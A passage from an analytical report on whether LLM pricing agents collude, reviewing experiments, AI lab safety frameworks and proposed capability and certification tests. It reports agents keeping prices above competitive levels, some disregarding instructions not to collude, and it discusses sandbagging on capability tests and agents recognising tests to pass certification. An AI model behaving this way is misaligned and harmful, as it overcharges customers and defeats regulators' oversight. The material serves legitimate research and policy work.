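Retaliation does not easily explain the mixed pair's prices, because the threat of future losses cannot deter an agent that ignores the future. Price leadership can explain most of the gap. If the patient seller knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable immediate reply, its best policy is to hold a price of about 1.65, which leads the rival to raise its price to about 1.55. The two prices average 8 percent above the competitive level, and both firms earn more than they would by competing. In the run that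 Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The match could be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that two sellers can overcharge customers by 8 percent without any punishment.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, responded to the same instructions much more strongly but much less sensibly. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both firms charge 2.31, Δ is only about 0.14. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, a price barely above cost at which each firm earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. A large response to the discount factor therefore does not by itself show strategic skill.

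### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers while keeping the model and its patience the same. They compared every price with the two-firm competitive price of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as firms enter. The next table recalculates the increases using each market's own competitive price. The last column is a price index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

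| Sellers | Average price | Published increase | Corrected increase | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 periods, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion did not emerge. Customers still overpaid by about 15 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the published number uses the lowest price in the market for runs that did not settle.

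Three sellers colluded more completely than two. The monopoly price for three firms is exactly 2.00, a round number that sellers can easily settle on without communicating. The index fell by 0.74 when the number of sellers rose from three to five, about as much as it fell when two patient agents became myopic.

### A smaller rival

The experiment that changed capability most directly replaced one of the two patient agents, a model with 32 billion parameters, with a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model. The average final price was 1.78, or 21 percent above the competitive price, compared with 1.80 when both agents used the larger version. The drop of 2.6 cents is small but probably real, because the runs varied so little.

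The mixed-size pairs took much longer to settle, 458 periods on average compared with 195, but the delay may not have helped customers. In the run described in detail, prices were higher before they settled than afterwards. Over the first 344 periods, the large model's price averaged 1.82 and the small model's averaged 1.89.

Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader in that run. It changed its price 48 times, compared with 83 for the smaller model, and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times in those 344 periods. The smaller model gradually began to follow it. Once the smaller model had settled into a narrow range around 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earns about 15 percent more than the smaller one. The more capable agent seems to have used its skill first to establish a high price and then to take the larger share of the profit.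 In Lee's markets, by contrast, the model that led prices up earned less than the ones that undercut it.

This experiment shows that a less capable partner did not break up a cartel of two, but it provides little evidence about how capability in general affects collusion. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair of small models, so the experiment does not show whether two such models would have formed a cartel. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to strategic skill, and both versions had learned to reason from the same parent model.

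The type of rival mattered more than its size. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32B agent with a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner, prices did not settle in any run. The lower of the two prices after 1,000 periods averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price while the Q-learner kept changing its own. Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learners lose most of their collusion when paired with a new partner, so unfamiliarity may explain the failure better than a lack of skill on either side.

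### Planting a worry about price wars

Fish and colleagues came closest to manipulating what an agent expects of its rival. Their GPT-4 agents wrote plans in every period, so the researchers could return to an earlier period of a finished run, replace an agent's plans, erase its other notes and see what price it would charge next. They did this for periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, with three different sentences about price wars. One advised the agent to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins."

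The planted sentences raised the next price by 3.9 cents on average, about 9 percent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 5.8 cents when the prompt mentioned undercutting and 2.0 cents when it repeated the goal of long-run profit. Agents with the second prompt already wrote more about avoiding price wars, so they had less room to change.

Erasing the notes could have affected prices by itself. To control for this, Fish and colleagues also used the same procedure to plant sentences in favor of undercutting, and the next price fell by 3.8 cents. The 7.7-cent difference between the two treatments is a better measure of the effect of the planted sentences, since the notes were erased in both.

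The experiment shows that an agent's plans influence its prices. It is weaker evidence about opponent modeling, because a sentence that advises against undercutting is an instruction as well as a forecast, and an agent may follow its own notes. The planted sentences also changed which risks the agent considered, whether or not those risks were real, and did not make it better at predicting a rival.

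Fish and colleagues' price data raise some doubt about whether it was. The researchers estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the long-run-profit prompt, a rival's 10-cent cut was associated with a price about 1 cent lower in the next period, and nearly half of that drop carried over into the period after. With the undercutting prompt, the immediate response was only 0.2 cents.

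Retaliation that mild would not deter a seller that understood it. Suppose a firm gains 0.074 by cutting its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 for one period. At the estimated rates for the long-run-profit prompt, the rival's response would cost the firm only about 0.026 over all later periods. The firm would do even better by staying at 1.66, because the rival would settle at about 1.87 and the firm would earn 0.39 per period instead of 0.34.

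These estimates come from price changes during ordinary play, and the agents might have punished a large, deliberate cut much more harshly. If they would not have done so, prices stayed up more because the agents feared a price war than because one was likely, and an agent with a more accurate model of its rival would have charged less.

Changing the prompt was another one-factor experiment, and it had by far the larger effect. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the long-run-profit prompt, they could already say that a lower price usually sells more. The remark about undercutting therefore changed what the agents attended to without giving them new information. When the researchers gave two competing firms different prompts, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. The other firm charged less than it would have if both had the long-run-profit prompt, but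 still more than the competitive price.

### What an agent sees

Bichler and colleagues varied one feature of an agent's set-up at a time and found that the information the agent had mattered far more than its output format.

Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect with a different model. When they hid the rival's past prices from just one of two patient agents, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 and the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23. In one run, the agent without this information kept its price at 1.60 even when the other agent charged more, and the other agent eventually undercut it.

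The information an agent receives may affect the kind of reasoning it does as well as the price it reaches. Bichler and colleagues studied agents in a market for identical products. Two agents that received summaries of their own results and revised their price probabilities every 25 periods soon reached near-competitive prices. In the same market, agents that saw full histories and set a price every period kept prices high. The two set-ups also used different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

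The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate the agents with summaries. The rule keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts some weight toward prices that have recently earned more, and is cautious about prices above the one it currently favors. It does not forecast the rival's behavior. When they put the rule in the agent's place in 70 simulated games, its final price was within 0.02 of the agent's on average, closer than any other mechanism they tried.

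The language model therefore priced much like a simple program, even though it knows about cartels and price wars. It still took more than 70 percent of the profit against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The set-up left it able to make money but gave it little chance to use any ability it had to coordinate.

### Agents with self-interested or moral preferences

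Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changed disposition more directly than a prompt can. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of worked solutions to simple economic games, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice.

One version of GPT-4o learned from solutions for a player that maximizes its own payoff. The other learned from solutions for a player that also considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does, a moral principle associated with Immanuel Kant. Both versions and the original model then set prices in a repeated two-firm market.

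| Model | Prices under a prompt that leaned toward collusion | Prices under a prompt that stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to monopoly | Modestly above competitive |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above competitive | Competitive |
| Moral version | Lowest of the three, but above competitive | Well below competitive |

The two fine-tuned versions began as the same model and went through the same kind of training, yet the moral one charged less under both prompts. This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of the hypothesis, in which disposition adds no predictive power.

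The direction of the effect is surprising. A seller that picks the price that would be best for it if both firms charged the same should choose 1.92, the monopoly price. If it gives equal weight to that goal and to its own immediate profit, its equilibrium price in the test market is 1.71, the same as if it cared half as much about its rival's profit as about its own. By this calculation, the moral version should have charged more than the self-interested one. The moral version seems to have learned something broader than the formula behind its training examples, perhaps a concern for fairness that extended to customers, who do not appear in a prisoner's dilemma.

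Cooperativeness scores would therefore have been an unreliable predictor of collusion among these three agents. Lu and colleagues found that the original GPT-4o cooperates more than its own payoffs justify, and it charged the most, as one would expect if cooperativeness predicts collusion. But the version trained on the moral principle charged the least, even though that principle also favors cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

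Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original isolates the effect of preferences less well than comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other. Training on games that end after each player has moved may have taught the self-interested model to disregard retaliation. If so, it set lower prices partly because it gave less weight to future rounds, and the training changed its strategic capability as well as its preferences.

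### Telling agents not to collude

An instruction not to collude tests both whether an agent will follow a rule and whether it knows how to. Keppo and colleagues added one to the prompts of GPT-5-mini agents and found it very effective. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that collusion persisted despite such an instruction. This position paper, which argues for testing agents before they may set prices, mainly used a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but also includes a smaller test of GPT-5.4. The table's Δ values for GPT-5-mini assume that both firms always charged the average price.

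| Model | Usual instructions: price | Δ | Told not to collude: price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.31 | 0.14 | 1.04 | −1.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

The 7B model charged more when given the instruction, but its profits fell, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. Adding an encyclopedia's definition of a cartel raised the price again, to 2.07, and brought Δ to almost zero. A regulator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the definition had prevented collusion, even though customers were paying more.

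These failures look more like incompetence than disobedience. The 7B model was a poor seller even without a rival. It captured 72 percent of the available profit when told to maximize profit and 88 percent when told to maximize demand. When told to minimize prices, it still charged an average of 1.32 for a unit that cost 1.00. An instruction to collude did raise Δ, from 0.44 to 0.61, but that instruction was easier to follow because the prompt explained that the two firms should raise prices together. To follow the opposite instruction, an agent has to work out what a competitive price would be.

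GPT-5.4 appeared to manage this almost perfectly, but its task was easier because every run began with one round of prices within five cents of the competitive level. An agent could comply by keeping its price unchanged. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment had no such starting point, and GPT-5-mini overshot, selling at almost no profit. This benefits customers in the short run, but few firms would accept it, and a firm that lost money this way would probably delete the instruction.

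The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One warns that reasoning models collude even when told not to, but in its own experiments the small model did this and the stronger one did not. Greater ability is the most plausible explanation for why the instruction worked, but it is not established, because the three models differ in much besides ability and the wording of the instructions also differed.

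Threats had little effect on the 7B model's prices. Telling the agents that the government was monitoring their behavior lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.62, and having another agent impose fines lowered it to 1.64. Both changes could be due to chance. The fines averaged about 4 percent of profits, which may have been too small to matter. The researchers could, however, raise or lower the same model's prices by altering its internal activity, and its written reasoning did not look correspondingly more or less collusive.

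### How the effects compare

Where the studies give prices for the two-firm test market, the price index puts their effects on a common scale.

| Change | Prices | Change in price index |
|---|---|---|
| One of two 32B models replaced by a 14B model | 1.80 to 1.78 | −0.06 |
| Agent's plans replaced by a warning about price wars | 3.9 cents higher | +0.09 |
| Agent's plans replaced by advice to undercut | 3.8 cents lower | −0.08 |
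| One of two patient agents made myopic | 1.80 to 1.62 | −0.40 |
| Rival's past prices hidden from one agent | 1.80 to 1.58 | −0.50 |
| Both patient agents made myopic | 1.80 to 1.47 | −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 told not to collude | 1.55 to 1.47 | −0.18 |
| 7B model told not to collude | 1.67 to 1.90 | +0.51 |

Goals and information, both of which the firm controls, moved prices far more than model size did. The comparison is unfair to capability, however, because δ fell from 0.95 to 0, nearly its whole range, while model size fell only from 32 to 14 billion parameters, and for only one of the two sellers. The planted sentences also had only one period to affect prices. A worry that stayed in an agent's notes for 300 periods might have had a much larger effect.

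The evidence on disposition is a ranking of three agents, but the differences between them were not small. Under the prompt that leaned toward collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, while the self-interested version charged only moderately more than the competitive price. Changing the prompt had a similarly large effect on the original model. It had the smallest effect on the moral version, so disposition may matter partly because it makes an agent less sensitive to how its owner words the task.

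The weak form of the hypothesis concerns agents in the same market with the same instructions, both of which a tester can hold constant. Large deployment effects are therefore not evidence against it, but they make results harder to compare across studies.

They also suggest that the effects of capability and deployment depend on each other. For example, an agent that cannot find the competitive price cannot obey an instruction to charge it. Experiments that change one factor at a time will miss such interactions. A better design would test a small and a large model from the same family, each with and without an instruction not to collude, and each playing against copies of itself. If prices varied as little between runs as they did for Keppo and colleagues' patient agents, ten runs of each of the four combinations could be enough to detect a difference as small as five cents in the instruction's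 effect on the two models.

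## Using capability to assess collusion risk

Nobody can test every model with every prompt, market and set of rivals, so an easy-to-run measure that shows where to test first would be useful. AI developers already use such measures for other dangers. In capability-based risk assessment, a developer or regulator measures what a model can do and applies further tests or safeguards if it crosses a set threshold, even if it has never caused harm.

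OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. The company determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

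Thresholds like this began as company policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy required safeguards for each level of capability, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on such policies.

### What current frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but it does not mention collusion between agents. Anthropic's system cards show that it studies price-fixing outside the policy.

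OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It mentions a model "colluding with oversight models", which means evading supervision with the help of the AI systems meant to monitor it. Price-fixing is not one of the framework's risk categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, does not mention collusion. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but not price-fixing.

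Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds. In the September 2025 version, these cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

Collusion between AI agents would have trouble meeting OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Collusion between pricing agents is plausible, and researchers can measure it in a simulated market. But simple learning programs could already collude in 2020, so it may not count as new, and regulators can sometimes remedy high prices afterwards. Economic harm counts as severe if it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. At an overcharge of 10 percent, agents would have to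 collude over $2 trillion of sales to cost customers $200 billion. Collusion in thousands of small markets might eventually cost that much without any one case attracting attention.

The EU comes closer to covering collusion in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks and consider a model's propensities, or behavioral tendencies, as well as its capabilities. An appendix includes lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems among these propensities, so providers have some reason to test for price-fixing, although it is not one of the four mandatory risks.

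However, the European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also covers models rather than complete AI systems, though providers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model. Collusion depends heavily on that software and on the instructions a firm gives its agent.

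### Three possible tests

A regulator could use general capability as the trigger for assessing collusion risk. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its *Recital 110* states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A rule like this is easy to apply because the developer already knows how much computation it used, but computation is only an indirect measure of strategic skill.

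A second option is to test strategic skill directly, using rivals whose behavior the tester controls. Suppose the rival in the two-firm test market currently charges the monopoly price of 1.92. The agent sees enough of the rival's past behavior to work out its pricing rule, then has to choose a price.

| Rival's rule | Agent's situation | Most profitable move |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.92 | No known end | Cut to 1.66 |
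| Answers a cut with one period at 1.47, then returns to 1.92 | No known end, δ = 0.5 | Cut to 1.66 |
| Same | No known end, δ = 0.8 | Stay at 1.92 |
| Charges 1.47 forever after any cut | Known last period | Cut to 1.66 |

These questions test whether the agent looks ahead and recognizes when undercutting is profitable. The tester can add the forecasting test, in which an agent's forecasts with and without a price cut should be the same for the rival that always charges 1.92 and differ by 0.45 for the rivals that punish.

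The capability test must include questions where the right answer is to cut the price. If the right answer were always to keep the price high, an agent that merely preferred high prices would score well, and the test could not distinguish skill from a tendency to collude.

The third option is to simulate the market with the agent the firm plans to use, including its prompt and tools. This measures the outcome that matters but takes much more work than a skill test, which needs a few hundred answers. With two agents, 20 runs of 300 periods require 12,000 pricing decisions. Testing five prompts against four kinds of rival would raise that to 240,000.

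In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents running on Google's Gemini choose how much of each of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent had specialized in a different product after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the competition, the agents took five rounds to specialize partially. Jain and Kiran call this market division, but specialization alone does not show collusion. Their recommendation that firms test several wordings before deployment is still sound.

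### An invented example with 20 models

Suppose a regulator simulates a market with each of 20 models and finds that six of them collude. It then checks how well cheaper tests would have identified those six. A false alarm is a flagged model that does not collude, and a miss is a colluding model that the test fails to flag. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Models flagged | Colluders caught | False alarms | Misses |
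|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperativeness test | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Skill test, high cutoff | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Skill test, middle cutoff | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Skill test, low cutoff | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The skill test with the middle cutoff appears to do better than chance. Flagging eight models at random would catch 2.4 colluders on average, and would catch at least five less than 2 percent of the time. The size threshold does not appear to do better than chance, because about a third of random choices of seven models would catch at least three colluders.

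The best cutoff depends on what happens to the flagged models. If the regulator only runs a full simulation on them, each false alarm leads to one unnecessary simulation. The middle cutoff then requires eight simulations and misses one colluder, while the low cutoff requires 12 and misses none. The four extra simulations are probably worth running to catch a model that might set prices in thousands of shops. But if the regulator bans flagged models from setting prices, using the low cutoff means banning six harmless ones.

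The skill test's score could also be misleading. If eight of the 14 harmless models are too incompetent to run a business, and the skill test flags none of them at the middle cutoff, 12 competent models remain, half of which collude. Choosing eight of those 12 at random would catch five or more colluders 27 percent of the time, so the evidence that the test can distinguish competent colluders from competent competitors would be weak.

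These results also would not show that skill predicts collusion better than cooperativeness does. When each test flagged eight models, the skill test caught only one more colluder than the cooperativeness test.

A test that works well in this group could raise mostly false alarms in a group where collusion is rarer. If only one model in 20 colluded, and the middle cutoff still caught five in six colluders and wrongly flagged three in 14 of the others, about five of every six flagged models would not be colluders.

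### Objections to capability thresholds

A size threshold misses small models, some of which overcharge customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that the model learns from. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations,

about a sixteenth of the EU threshold. Yet a 7B model kept prices above the competitive level in the experiments behind the certification proposal.

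Lowering the threshold would bring in many models that never set a price. The safety chapter's chairs already warn that the current threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. It would make more sense to require a check of any agent, whatever its size, that sets prices in a market with few sellers.

A skill test could fail to flag the same 7B model, which was a poor seller even without a rival. A Q-learning program can't take the test because it doesn't answer questions. A low score may show that an agent is unlikely to plan retaliation, but it doesn't show that the agent will charge a fair price.

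General capability grades are also too coarse, since cheap models with similar grades earned anything from near-monopoly to below-competitive profits in Lee's markets. This objection is less serious for a test that targets a model's ability to predict a rival. Lee did not measure that ability. It might explain some of the differences in profit, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Outcomes also depend on an agent's prompt, the information it sees and its rivals, so a skilled agent might compete in one deployment and collude in another. Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. An agent can therefore affect customers of firms that do not use it.

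For other risks, OpenAI handles this kind of uncertainty by testing for the most a model can do. It uses the best available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. For collusion, this approach would probably show that most competent models can keep prices high under some prompt, but a regulator would learn little about which models will do so in a particular shop. It would be better for the developer to test a model's skill once, and for the firm deploying it to simulate its own market with its own prompt.

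A skilled model could also avoid scrutiny by deliberately doing badly on capability tests. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and, when it cannot overcome the problem, assumes a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. Banning models that score high would increase the risk, because developers would then have a reason to prefer models that score low.

These objections limit the use of capability scores. Collusion by deliberate retaliation probably requires some strategic skill, but many skilled agents will not collude. A high score would therefore justify testing an agent further, but not restricting it. High skill also can't be the only reason to test an agent, since overcharging by habit or mistake requires so little skill.

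### Certification by observed behavior

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes testing agents' behavior directly. Any reasoning agent would need a certificate before making market decisions, and the firm deploying it would have to show that the agent does not undermine competition.

The argument starts with evidence of intent. Prosecutors can rarely prove a tacit agreement between people, but they may find emails or witnesses. With AI agents, the natural substitute would be their written reasoning. But when the researchers altered the 7B model's internal activity, its reasoning did not reveal the change in its behavior. Δ ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the alteration. When the same model was asked to judge from the written reasoning whether the agent was colluding, its estimated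 probability stayed between 32 and 34 percent. A panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change.

This is good evidence that a regulator can't rely on written reasoning alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers altered the model's internals, and an unaltered agent's reasoning might be more informative.

The proposal sets out four principles for a certificate:

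- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- Testers judge an agent by its prices and profits rather than its stated intentions, and require sensible prices near the competitive level.
- Each agent faces a range of rivals, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template and lapses if the firm changes the instructions, trains the model further or alters its internal activity.

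The requirement for sensible prices catches agents that charge so much that their profits fall. For example, when the researchers described the market as an abstract mathematics problem, the 7B model charged 2.83 and its Δ was −1.31.

The price estimates are also imprecise. With the ordinary profit-maximizing prompt, the estimate of the model's average price from 20 runs had a margin of error of about seven cents either way. A test with that margin could not reliably detect an overcharge of 4 percent. Halving the margin would take 80 runs for each prompt and set of rivals, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

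One of the four main objections the proposal's defenders answer is that collusion in a simple simulated market is weak evidence about real ones. They reply that real markets have stable competitors, predictable seasons and repeated contact, all of which make coordination easier. But real sellers may also face more rivals and have less information, both of which reduced prices in several experiments. The defenders make a stronger point when they note that regulators cannot measure collusion as precisely in a real market as in a simulation, because nobody knows the real market's true demand formula.

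Others object that machines should not face a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's prices. The certification paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, not because it is harmless. That reason no longer applies if AI agents make tacit collusion easy. This is a persuasive argument for a new rule, but it depends on agents in real markets colluding more reliably than people, which the experiments do not establish.

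A third objection is that courts can adapt existing law, and California has already made it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The defenders reply that judging firms by prices alone would punish some whose high prices had innocent causes. Testing before deployment partly avoids this problem, because the tester knows the competitive price. But if a firm's certified agent later raised prices, a court would still have difficulty telling whether the cause was innocent.

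Finally, some consider certification premature because they expect technical safeguards or competition between AI suppliers to solve the problem. The counterargument is that firms have a reason to buy whichever agent earns the most, even if customers suffer. That seems right, but the claim that collusion persists despite safeguards rests mainly on results from the 7B model, and GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price when told not to collude. Requiring a certificate for every reasoning agent would be a needless expense if a tested instruction and regular checks were enough for the stronger ones.

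The same kind of internal adjustment could also make the model compete, lowering its average price to 1.49. Adjustments built from the same examples worked at different price levels and in models from another family, but worked less well when only some of the sellers had them. A broad certificate could cover a model with this adjustment built in. Since the opposite adjustment increases collusion, the certified adjustment would have to be hard for a firm to reverse.

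An agent might also recognize the test and price competitively only until it is certified, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during inspections. The proposal suggests looking for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity and suppressing them, but it does not show that this works for pricing agents. Regulators would also need to check agents after deployment.

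### What tests of disposition could add

Disposition will matter more to testers as models improve. If nearly every model is skilled enough to be flagged, the skill test will no longer help a regulator choose among them. Anthropic expects a similar change in how developers argue that a model will not commit sabotage. At first they can rely on what the model cannot do, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, they will probably also need evidence that it is not inclined to deceive or manipulate.

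A general cooperativeness score would be poor evidence of an agent's collusion risk. A more specific test would be to invite the agent to join a cartel, varying the penalty and the apparent chance of getting caught. An agent that refuses only when the penalty is high needs closer supervision than one that always refuses.

Another test could reveal whether an agent favors its rival or its customers. Suppose the market operates only once, the rival charges 1.47, and the agent must choose between 1.35 and 1.61. If the agent chooses 1.61 instead of 1.35, the rival earns 0.28 instead of 0.17, but buyers lose 0.12 in consumer surplus. The agent's own firm earns about 0.21 either way, so an agent that consistently picks the higher price seems to favor its rival. The tester would need to confirm that the agent understands who gains and loses from each price, and repeat the question with differently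 worded instructions. If the choice changes with the wording, the firm's prompt will probably matter more than any disposition the model has.
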